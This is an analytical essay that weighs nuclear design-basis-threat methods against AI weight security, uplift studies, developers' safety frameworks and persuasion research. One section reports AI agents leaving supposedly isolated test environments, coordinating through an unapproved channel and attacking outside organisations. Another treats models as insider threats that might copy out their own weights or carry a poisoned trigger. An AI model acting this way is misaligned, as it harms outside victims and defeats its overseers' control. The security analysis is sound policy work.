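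The delay disappears when the secret is small. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2024 report, applies the same five classes of attacker to the techniques that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to train. Such techniques halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A competitor that learns them can skip years of research, and an employee can give one away in a conversation. The researchers identified 44 methods of attack, six of them specific to this kind of secret, including drawing employees out in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Experts rated several of the 44 as feasible even for amateurs.

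Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up the knowledge so that few people know all of it, which restricts how researchers work together. They could easily reuse the attacker classes, but the asset no longer had a clear boundary. For AI developers, a description of the attacker seems easier to apply to a new asset than a boundary is.

### Work on the highest level

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has made the most detailed attempt to change that. It works with security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists, and published its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding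 to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware.

Under the draft, the weights sit in enclaves inside an isolated network. Each enclave occupies a single facility, runs only code that the developer has tested and signed, and physically limits how much data can leave. The buildings are shielded against electronic eavesdropping and follow American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Nobody enters the most sensitive areas alone.

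Some of the necessary technology does not exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory, and that the commercial threat models for such chips leave out physical attacks. There is also no reliable way to detect training data that a sophisticated attacker has poisoned. According to FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, existing standards do not define weights and training runs as critical data, so developers and data-centre operators either treat their sites as ordinary data centres or make up their own controls. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a report which found that neither existing data centres nor AI laboratories could prevent a state from stealing weights.

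*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private firms will not pay for SL5 protection on their own, because each added layer costs much more than the last and most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. It also argues that some of the powers needed belong only to governments. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues are less certain, and leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

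### The levels beside a design basis threat

RAND writes of "operational capacity" and Thiergart and colleagues write of a "threat model", but neither presents its list of attackers as a DBT for AI developers. Mitch and colleagues come closer in substance, because one of the regimes they outline would have the government enforce security standards on developers of high-risk models, partly to protect against nation-states. The table compares the two sets of attacker descriptions with a nuclear DBT.

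| Field | Nuclear DBT | RAND's levels | Draft SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | A state authority | Researchers | A non-profit task force |
| Who decides which attackers apply | The state | The developer | The developer, by choosing which models need SL5 |
| Asset | Nuclear or other radioactive material and its facility | Weights | Weights, research, software, inputs and outputs |
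| Acts | Theft and sabotage | Theft or copying | Theft, tampering and disruption |
| Outside attackers | Number, weapons, tools and tactics | People, time, budget and infrastructure | The same fields, for the top class only |
| Insiders | May be part of any attack | Grouped with criminal syndicates | Five grades of vetting and monitoring |
| Fitted to one site | Yes | No | No |
| Responsibility above the ceiling | The state | Unassigned | Unassigned |
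| Publication | Restricted | Public | Public |

RAND's descriptions are more like a representative threat statement than a DBT, because they are not specific to a site and they lead to lists of measures. RAND places its levels closer to the prescriptive approach, though it does not intend them as a compliance regime. The higher levels also include performance tests. At SL3, an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code tries to break in, and at SL4, testers repeatedly try to steal the weights. The IAEA similarly allows states to combine prescriptive rules with performance tests.

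AI lacks the policy step in which a state decides how strong an attacker the operator must be able to defeat. RAND describes only the protection that would probably be needed against each class of attacker. A developer can choose SL2 and meet it, and a foreign intelligence service could still copy its best model. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers are asked to state which attackers they intend to withstand, whereas in a DBT the authority decides this.

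The missing ceiling matters most for the fifth class. A nuclear operator does not have to defeat a thousand specialists with a billion dollars and the backing of a foreign state. Such an attack would probably be beyond the design basis, and the state would plan its own response and coordinate it with the operator's. The same division in AI might make developers responsible for defending against criminals, insiders and perhaps routine espionage, and leave the rest to governments. At present, a developer that wants protection against the fifth class has to work out for itself which parts of that protection a government might provide.

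None of these gaps makes a DBT for weights impossible. The asset has a clear boundary, at least for the files themselves, and theft and sabotage cover most of what an attacker could do to them. A regulator could take RAND's classes, choose a ceiling, add local details and have testers attack the resulting defences. It would need to update its description of attackers' skills often, but the first and third of the four conditions are nearly met.

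### What perfect protection would leave open

Even if a developer achieves this and nobody can ever steal its weights, the uplift is still 15 percentage points if the novices in the earlier laboratory example are paying customers. RAND explicitly excludes the misuse of legitimate access from its scope. It also excludes models whose weights are already public, because guarding one copy of a file is useless when anyone can download it.

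The draft SL5 standard describes an isolated network for developing, training and using models inside the company. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a laboratory close to automating its own research, where a model is worth more as a researcher than as a product. RAND also thought that serving customers from an SL5 system would need further research. The strongest proposed boundary therefore suits a model that outsiders cannot use. That leaves out much of the problem, because the question of what permitted users might do with such a model hardly arises.

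Security and capability assessment depend on each other in two ways. First, a developer needs to know how dangerous a model is before it can decide whether the weights need SL2 or SL4 protection, just as nuclear authorities need to know what is in a vault before they decide how to guard it. Second, weak security can undermine a favourable assessment. Any claim that refusals and classifiers make a model safe to offer relies on the weights staying secure, because a thief can run the model without those safeguards. Even strong security, however, cannot establish that the model is safe to offer.

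### Models that reached outside systems

Models can carry out attacks as well as be stolen. In 2026, several developers found that models had attacked other organisations during testing or training.

The largest known case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of AI agents, which are models that use software tools and carry out long tasks on their own. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents were in supposedly isolated environments. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), said that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

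The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). By then the attack had been over for a week, so OpenAI was well past the critical detection point.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that two Claude models and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during tests, some of them as early as April. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the company had set up the tests incorrectly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs.

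Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, which might be tolerable if a developer ran a model a few times a month. Over 50 further independent runs at the same rate, the chance of at least one unsanctioned action would be about 99 per cent. This estimate is rough, because a rate from one set of tests may not apply to other models or other work. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic cannot be used to improve it, because they are cases that came to light rather than a sample. They do show that a model can leave its test environment and do damage elsewhere without an outside attacker stealing it.

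### Whether such a model is an insider

In nuclear security, the IAEA defines insiders as individuals with authorised access to a facility, its activities or its sensitive information who could commit or assist a malicious act. An AI model that a developer uses for its own research has such access. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, warns that an internally deployed model might try to copy itself out of the company's systems. Thiergart and colleagues call misaligned or compromised models "a distinct form of insider threat".

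Several kinds of human insider have close counterparts among models. A DBT distinguishes insiders who take part in an attack from those who only help it along. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe internal coding assistants that might provide unplanned help by revealing restricted information to staff who are not authorized to see it. The IAEA also warns of collusion, in which an insider helps an outsider gain access. An outsider who poisons a model's training data so that the model sends out secrets when it receives a certain signal has in effect recruited an insider before the model is deployed.

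The comparison is harder to make for motive. The IAEA lists money, politics, ideology, grievance and coercion, and an employer can look for signs of these. Under the draft SL5 standard, vetting staff interview candidates for the most sensitive posts and speak to their referees. A model has no debts, employment history or former colleagues. METR thought the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, a motive no background check would be designed to detect. The closest equivalent to vetting a model is testing it, and at OpenAI and Anthropic the break-ins happened during tests.

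Nuclear sites rely on a two-person rule, under which no one may do certain things alone, and the draft SL5 standard requires two people to authorise critical operations on protected models. If two employees would each wrongly approve a dangerous request once in 100 times, and their errors are independent, both would approve it once in 10,000 times. Two copies of one model with the same individual error rate, making the same mistakes, would both approve it once in 100 times. Copies need not all behave alike, since some 500 of the OpenAI agents did not join the attack, but a developer could not assume that their errors would be independent.

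In RAND's third class, insiders have good access but far less skill and money than a criminal syndicate, which is a reasonable assumption about most disgruntled employees. A model that can break into another company's systems fits neither this class nor the fifth. It combines an insider's access with a professional hacker's skill, and the developer may be running hundreds of copies. But even 1,200 agents are not equivalent to the fifth class's thousand specialists, who have years to work and a state behind them.

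The target of the attack is also different. An insider in a DBT threatens the site where he or she works, by stealing its material or sabotaging its equipment. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the victims were other organisations. The agents were outsiders to Hugging Face, which had to defend itself against them. OpenAI's weights could have been safe throughout, and a DBT that listed only theft and sabotage at OpenAI's site would have left out the attack that occurred.

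If a model did copy its own weights to an outside server, it would be both the attacker and the stolen asset. Guards at a nuclear site can take plutonium away from a dishonest technician, but a developer cannot separate a model from its own capabilities. The developer can still withhold the weights file, because a model can run without permission to read or send its own weights. The limit on outbound data works the same way whether a spy, an employee or the model is trying to move them. Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against states and against misaligned models largely overlap, although their first draft has no measures specifically for misaligned models. The draft's design puts experiments run by AI models in confined environments outside the enclaves that hold the weights.

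In some respects a model is easier to guard against than an employee. A developer can record everything the model does, run it through the same situation thousands of times, and shut down every copy at once. But these abilities help only if someone monitors the model. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point during the three-day attack if it had known what they were doing.

An authority could include such a model in a developer's DBT, because the IAEA defines adversaries by their attributes. It would leave the motive open, because the IAEA advises caution about intentions, and record the number of copies, the tools and networks they could reach, and their skills. It would also have to add attacks on outside systems to the list of acts. Most of this information would come from the developer's records, but the authority would need a capability assessment of the model's skills before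 it could add this attacker to the DBT.

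## Attackers whose skill depends on the model

Human attackers who use a model raise the same problem as a model that attacks by itself, because nobody can describe their skill without first assessing the model. The second condition for a DBT is that the attacker's ability does not depend on the asset. A nuclear authority relies on this condition from the first step, when it decides which groups to leave out.

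### Why the screening becomes circular

The IAEA lets an authority exclude a group that lacks the capability for an act with unacceptable consequences. This is sensible at a reactor. If a group of protesters has bolt cutters but no explosives, and nobody could cause a serious release without explosives, the authority can exclude the protesters. Nothing it later learns about the reactor will change the fact that they lack explosives.

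Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model would help people attack the computers of water companies. It screens attackers in the same way, dropping every group that cannot break into such a network today, which leaves a few intelligence agencies and criminal syndicates. Testers give the model to experienced hackers who resemble these groups, find that they do little better with it, and report low uplift. The result may be accurate, but it covers only the people who needed the least help, because the government dropped everyone who was not capable without the model before the test began.

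To choose correctly which groups to include as attackers in the assessment, the government would have to know what each group could do with the model, which is what it wanted to learn from the assessment.

Under the nuclear guide, authorities should not exclude a group on the grounds that existing fences would stop it. An equivalent rule for AI would be not to exclude a group on the grounds that it has no model yet. But a group with a new model is much harder to imagine than a site without its fence, because removing the fence leaves the attackers' abilities unchanged, while adding the model changes them by an unknown amount.

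Other parts of the guide help a little. The IAEA tells authorities to consider possible technological developments and credible capabilities that no adversary has demonstrated. It also tells them to record why they excluded a group, and to reconsider the group if new information affects those reasons. An authority that followed this advice would reconsider every group it had excluded for lack of skill whenever a much better model came out, but it would still need someone to tell it how much skill the model supplies.

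### The strongest attacker and the number of attackers

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that an attack requires a skill of 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Ten groups are at 8, and 1,000 are at 6. A new model adds two points to the groups at 6 but nothing to the groups at 8, who already know everything they could learn from it. The number of groups capable of the attack rises from 10 to 1,010.

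Most of these groups have no wish to attack anyone. If one group in 1,000 has the intent, whatever its skill, the expected number of groups that are both willing and able is

without the model: 10 × 0.001 = 0.01

with the model: 1,010 × 0.001 = 1.01

If the groups' intentions are independent, the chance that at least one group is both willing and able rises from about 1 per cent to about 64 per cent.

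A DBT based on the strongest credible attacker would not change, because that attacker's skill is still 8. The IAEA tells states to consider how often attacks might occur when they assess the national threat. But its model form has a row for the number of people in an attacking team and no row for the number of teams that could mount the attack.

For the operator of a single site, this omission is usually reasonable. A defence that can beat a team with a skill of 8 is equally good against each such team, however many there are. But no defence is perfect, and in the earlier Sandia example an attack had a 0.24 chance of success. If every willing and able group attacked that site once, the model would raise the expected number of successful attacks from 0.0024 to about 0.24. The site would still meet its DBT, but its risk would be 101 times as high. The operator could ignore P_A, the likelihood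 of attack, only while it stayed the same, and the model has raised it.

Someone who assesses the model has to add up the whole population:

expected willing and able groups = the sum, over all skill levels, of (groups at that level × share with intent × chance that they can carry out the attack with the model)

This is harder to estimate than the skill of the strongest attacker, and the total depends heavily on guesses. If only one in 10,000 of the less skilled groups had the intent, the total would be 0.11 instead of 1.01, which is still eleven times the original 0.01. If the model added one point instead of two, no new groups would reach 8 and the total would stay at 0.01. A second one-point improvement would then bring in all 1,000 groups at once, so an assessor could not safely dismiss the first.

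The assumption that the strongest attackers gain nothing is also a simplification. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, AI agents widen the range of people who could use specialised biological software and can also "raise the ceiling", because experts can test and refine far more designs than before. The authority could account for the experts' gains in a DBT by raising the assumed skill from 8 to 9, but a DBT has no similar way to record the growth in the number of attackers at lower skill levels.

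### A study of 832 banned accounts

Developers' records of misuse give some idea of who is getting help. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of the tactics and techniques that hackers use, which gave them 13,873 observations.

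They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three components: the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm the user requested, and the observed or potential impact. About 33 per cent of the accounts scored as medium risk or higher in the first six months, and about 56 per cent in the second.

The usual formula for risk in cybersecurity multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any one of them is zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since a missing factor would stop it. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which users deserve defenders' attention, even when one factor is missing or unclear. In their example, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces malware that can spread by itself. Multiplication would give a risk of zero because the user has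 no harmful intent, even though the model has supplied working malware.

The IAEA's screening effectively multiplies factors that are each either 0 or 1, so a group without the capability scores zero and drops off the list, however strong its motive. An additive score would keep the group on the list, which is useful when a new model may be about to change its capability. But the total is neither a probability nor an amount of harm, and Guru and colleagues do not claim that it predicts successful attacks. An analyst could use their scores to decide whom to investigate, but not to fill in the population sum, because a group with no intent should count as zero there.

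Their most relevant finding is that users' technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28). They had removed sophistication from the score so that it wouldn't be correlated with itself. Assuming a linear relationship, skill would account for about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques a user tried was no better a predictor (r = 0.27). What users asked for mattered more. The 54 who had Claude help them move from one computer to others inside a network averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

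These users' own skill would have been a poor guide for an authority screening them by how worrying their activity was. But Anthropic chose these accounts because it had enough detail to classify their methods, so they are not a random sample of attackers, or even of banned accounts. This kind of selection can by itself weaken the correlation between skill and danger, because unskilled users who achieve nothing are unlikely to be investigated in detail, and leaving them out removes many of the cases in which both are low.

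The company also designed the score, which includes judgements about harm that had not yet happened. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise from 33 to 56 per cent. They also found that in the second half of the year users asked for less help building attack tools and more help exploring networks they had apparently already entered, which makes it less likely that detection explains the whole rise. Still, the study has no comparison group of similar attackers without Claude, so it cannot measure how much skill the model added.

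### Do sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers?

Anthropic goes further in its September 2026 misuse report, saying that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It had already argued in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) that one could no longer infer an attacker's skill from the complexity of an attack. That report described North Korean operatives who took remote programming jobs at technology companies to earn money for the regime. Such operatives used to need extensive training, but the ones Anthropic found appeared unable to do basic technical work, or even write professional messages, without an AI model.

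The newer report describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign using stolen API keys, which let software use a model at the key owner's expense. Working alone, the hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates, had AI agents search for unknown flaws in security products around the clock. One of their automated processes found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. A Russian espionage group used agents to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it.

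Anthropic concludes from the similar methods of lone individuals, criminals and states that the main difference between them is now their intent. If so, screening by capability would exclude hardly anyone. The authority would have to rely on motive and intention, but the IAEA warns it against excluding capable groups on those grounds. In the worked example, the result would depend on the guess that one group in 1,000 wants to attack. The expected number of willing and able groups would be 10.1 at one in 100 and 0.1 at one in 10,000.

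The cases do not fully support such a broad conclusion. Anthropic presents them as its most notable cases, not as typical misuse, and does not count the unskilled people who tried something similar and failed. It is also unclear how unskilled the successful attackers were. One of the two students had been an intern at a security company. The hacktivist built a custom scanner, an exploit and a search engine for stolen personal data, and may well have been a good programmer beforehand.

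The attacks mostly used familiar methods: stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and in several of the most serious cases a person directed every step. In much of what Anthropic describes, the model saved attackers labour. One criminal, who already had a history of breaking into hotel booking and financial platforms, attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. This kind of help increases the number of attacks but not the number of attackers. The distinction may matter little to victims, since ten groups that each attack 101 times as often would produce as many attacks as 1,010 groups at the original rate. It matters a great deal for the screening, because an authority would already have had those ten groups on its list.

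### A laboratory trial with novices

Separating the model's contribution from the user's own skill requires comparing similar people with and without the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study that did this between June and August 2025. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. A randomly chosen group of 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, and the organisers blocked AI tools on their devices.

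Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. The models ran without safety classifiers, so no one failed because of blocked answers. The judges did not know which participants had used a model.

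The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference, or uplift, was −1.4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the model group and 55.3 per cent of the internet group succeeded, but even this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

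Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the data. It estimates that a participant with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without it. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a more than twofold improvement. Participants with AI also got further through the procedures, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the organisers tracked.

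The models may still have made a difference. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would complete the core tasks. The observed rates were much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result does count against a very large effect, at least for beginners using the models of that summer.

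That was not obvious beforehand. One of the organisers, writing for METR (2026), recalls that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Participants in the trial had access to o3 and still struggled. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences or reagents, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

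For this kind of work, the second condition held up better than it seems to in cybersecurity. The participants' success depended mostly on things that the model did not give them. But even a modest effect adds up over a population. If 1,000 similar beginners tried the core tasks with only the internet, about 66 would complete them. If the trial's estimated ratio of 1.32 for those tasks applied, access to the model would raise this to about 87, with a range from about 45 to 155. These people would have completed separate and partly simplified exercises in a fully equipped laboratory, without obtaining the materials, setting up the laboratory or combining the steps into a working whole. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

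The trial also tested mostly beginners, whereas the danger in the worked example comes from groups just below the required skill of 8. If beginners start at 1 or 2, a model could add two points to everyone's skill and still leave nearly all the participants short of 8, but the same gain would be enough for someone already at 6 or 7. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the model's effect, but they could check this only for the cell-growing task, and nearly all their participants had very little experience.

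### Evidence since the trial

By October 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial using 2026 models. The review, published in September, still cites the 153-person study for randomised evidence on laboratory work. Earlier hands-on studies were very small or short. One of these pilots, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), argues for larger trials because they are more likely to capture how people and AI systems interact.

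Newer results from computer-based tasks look different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices worked through eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert results, the novices with models also beat the experts, who had used only the internet.

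The models working alone often did better still. This suggests that the worked example's arithmetic is wrong for tasks that a model can carry out by itself. A model that acts as a tutor adds to what people already know, so a person at 6 might reach 8 and a person at 2 might reach 4. If the model does the work, both might end up at 8. Suppose there are also 100,000 groups at a skill of 2. If a model adds two points to their skill, they remain incapable, and the capable population is still 1,010. If it does the whole job for them, the capable population rises to 101,010, and the expected number of willing and able groups rises from 1.01 to about 101.

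Laboratory work has offered some protection against attackers who rely on a model for their skill, because someone has to do it by hand, but that may change. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents on tasks that combine biology and software, reports that leading models match or exceed human experts. In one demonstration, an OpenAI model wrote and ran a protocol, and a liquid-handling robot used it to assemble DNA. This reduces the manual skill needed for one step, though the user still needs the robot.

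There is little controlled evidence on novices in cybersecurity, where the model can do most of the work of an attack. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed an undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI agent on practice problems from a national competition. One student's experience can suggest how a beginner uses such an agent, but it is not enough to estimate uplift. We therefore have a good comparison for laboratory work that models cannot yet do alone, but for real cyberattacks we have many reports and no comparison group.

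Even a large uplift on tasks need not raise the overall danger by as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the Hong trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These are only forecasts, but one would expect such a gap if the risk depends on more than novices' laboratory skill.

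### Adding the model to the attacker's tools

The best objection to this argument is that the IAEA's form already has a place for the model, among the attackers' tools and expertise. The method remained useful after criminals acquired the internet, encrypted phones and cheap drones, because authorities could add them to the description. Authorities could now add that the attackers have the best publicly available AI model.

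This works for a defender such as the hospital in the earlier example. The hospital can let testers use the model without knowing how much of their success they owe to it. It also does not need to count the people who could make the same attempt, unless it wants to estimate how often attacks will come. If the authority is unsure how much the model helps, it can err toward overestimating the help, and a mistake then results in some unnecessary protection. A nuclear operator can do the same for the computers at its plant.

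Adding the model to the list of an attacker's tools does not tell an assessor how much harm the model itself would cause. A company that makes vault doors can give a burglar a drill and measure how long the door lasts. A company that makes drills, however, wants to know how much burglary its new drill would cause. Even if it includes the drill in its description of the burglar, it still has to find out what burglars could do with the drill that they could not do before, and how many people would become capable burglars if they had one.

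Assuming the worst is also less attractive for the assessor. Assessors who assume that the model makes every user fully capable can't rule out any group for lack of skill, and would have to restrict the model regardless of what it can actually do. A hospital that overestimates its attackers buys some extra security, but a government that overestimates a model may keep a useful product from millions of people who would never have harmed anyone.

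An assessor can still fix in advance the skill that an attacker has before getting the model. Hong and colleagues did so when they admitted only people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. That starting point does not depend on the model under assessment, so the argument is no longer circular. But unlike a DBT, it does not state the ability that a defence has to beat. It also reverses the screening rule, since the assessor must keep the people who cannot yet carry out the attack. To find those whom the model would enable to carry it out, testers would have to repeat the comparison with students and trained professionals as well as beginners.

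## Harms that cannot be listed in advance

After identifying the right attackers, an assessor must still decide what they might do. The third condition for a DBT is a complete list of malicious acts. For a nuclear authority, that list has only two entries, theft and sabotage.

### Why two acts are enough at a nuclear site

The list is short because the authority is concerned only with harm from radiation. To cause a dangerous exposure, an attacker must either commit sabotage where the operator keeps the radioactive material or steal the material and use it somewhere else.

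The authority can still fail to imagine a method of attack, but any new method would have to target the same vault or cooling pumps, and the operator can list those.

The list also stays closed because the authority leaves some harms out. Attackers who cut a power station's transmission lines could black out a city without releasing any radiation, and a DBT concerned only with radiological consequences would not cover them. That is reasonable, because a regulator who approves the site's defences claims only that the described attackers cannot cause an unacceptable release or exposure. That claim follows if the defences defeat every theft and act of sabotage by those attackers.

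People can use a general-purpose model to do harm through almost any activity that involves text, software or advice. Nobody has found a way to divide those harms that is as simple as "here or somewhere else".

### What a passed test leaves open

Call the set of all severe harms to which a model could contribute H, and the set on the assessor's list L. Testers find that the model cannot contribute to any harm in L. The all-clear is the claim that it cannot contribute to any harm in H. To get from the test to the all-clear, the assessor needs a further premise:

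H ⊆ L

Tests based on a list of harms can reliably separate safe models from dangerous ones only if every severe harm is on the list. Suppose one severe harm is missing, and two models give identical results on every listed test, but only one can contribute to the missing harm. Both models pass, and their identical results cannot justify calling one safe and the other dangerous. Further tests on the listed harms would not help, because both models could pass those too.

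Assessors usually reason with probabilities, which makes the argument less absolute. Suppose that before testing there is a 10 per cent chance that a model can contribute to u. If models with this ability pass the listed tests as often as models without it, the chance after a pass is still 10 per cent. But u may depend on skills that the listed tests also measure. If 80 per cent of models without the ability pass, and only 40 per cent of models with it, the chance after a pass is

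(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.05

so the result has roughly halved the risk. The assessor would need evidence for the 80 and the 40, though, and it is hard to collect evidence about a harm that nobody has thought of. Without either a complete list or some known connection between the listed and unlisted harms, a pass says nothing about the unlisted ones.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the framework's capability levels, "because it should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to significant or severe harm. The company derives its most important levels from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, and it keeps looking for other areas of risk. Both practices are sensible, but the list of paths is incomplete if the company has failed to foresee an important one.

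### Three developers, three lists

The leading developers agree on some of the severe harms, but their lists differ, which suggests that these harms are not easy to list.

| Document | What it sets thresholds for | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Handled outside the framework |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation; AI research by AI; stealth and situational awareness | An exploratory threshold |
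| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research in key fields | Not part of these thresholds |

AI companies differ, for example, in how they classify nuclear and radiological weapons. Google DeepMind puts them in the same category as chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI made them a "Research Category", its term for capabilities that could pose severe risks but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions only chemical and biological weapons in its weapons thresholds.

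OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for cyber-attacks, but none of the Anthropic thresholds in the table is specifically about them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists both cyber operations and nuclear weapons among the threats that an earlier version of Anthropic's policy covered. METR compared the policies of twelve developers and found that biological weapons, cyber-attacks and automated AI research were the most common concerns. Only Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA covered persuasion. NVIDIA and Cohere, which builds models for businesses, listed illegal discrimination, but the three largest laboratories did not.

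Two developers may name the same harm but measure it differently. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from a model with the help available from the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 as its baseline. If 25 in 100 people succeed at a task with a new model, 20 with a 2023 model and 10 with the tools of 2021, the uplift is 5 percentage points against the 2023 baseline and 15 against the 2021 baseline.

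AI companies disagree partly about how serious a harm must be to count. OpenAI deliberately sets a high bar in its *Preparedness Framework* and leaves many lesser harms to its other safety work. Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company says the policy "is not designed to be comprehensive". In 2026, Google DeepMind added a second, lower kind of threshold for harm that is significant but not severe.

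The lists also change. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

### Persuasion as a test case

The largest difference in the table concerns persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework covers, a change that some critics singled out, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its threshold for harmful manipulation.

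In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets new legal requirements, including the EU's Code of Practice, which lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. The new framework covers harmful manipulation alongside cyber-attacks, weapons and loss of control, so persuasion is now included in one of OpenAI's frameworks but not in another.

The best evidence on the capability itself came after these decisions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, were randomly assigned to a text conversation with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as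 a control, an AI that chatted about something neutral, and then rated the proposal again. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether they were talking to a person.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to give the humans a fair chance. They ran a tournament with 1,154 online workers to find the most persuasive, and recruited debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many percentage points each group moved opinions compared with the control conversation.

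| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

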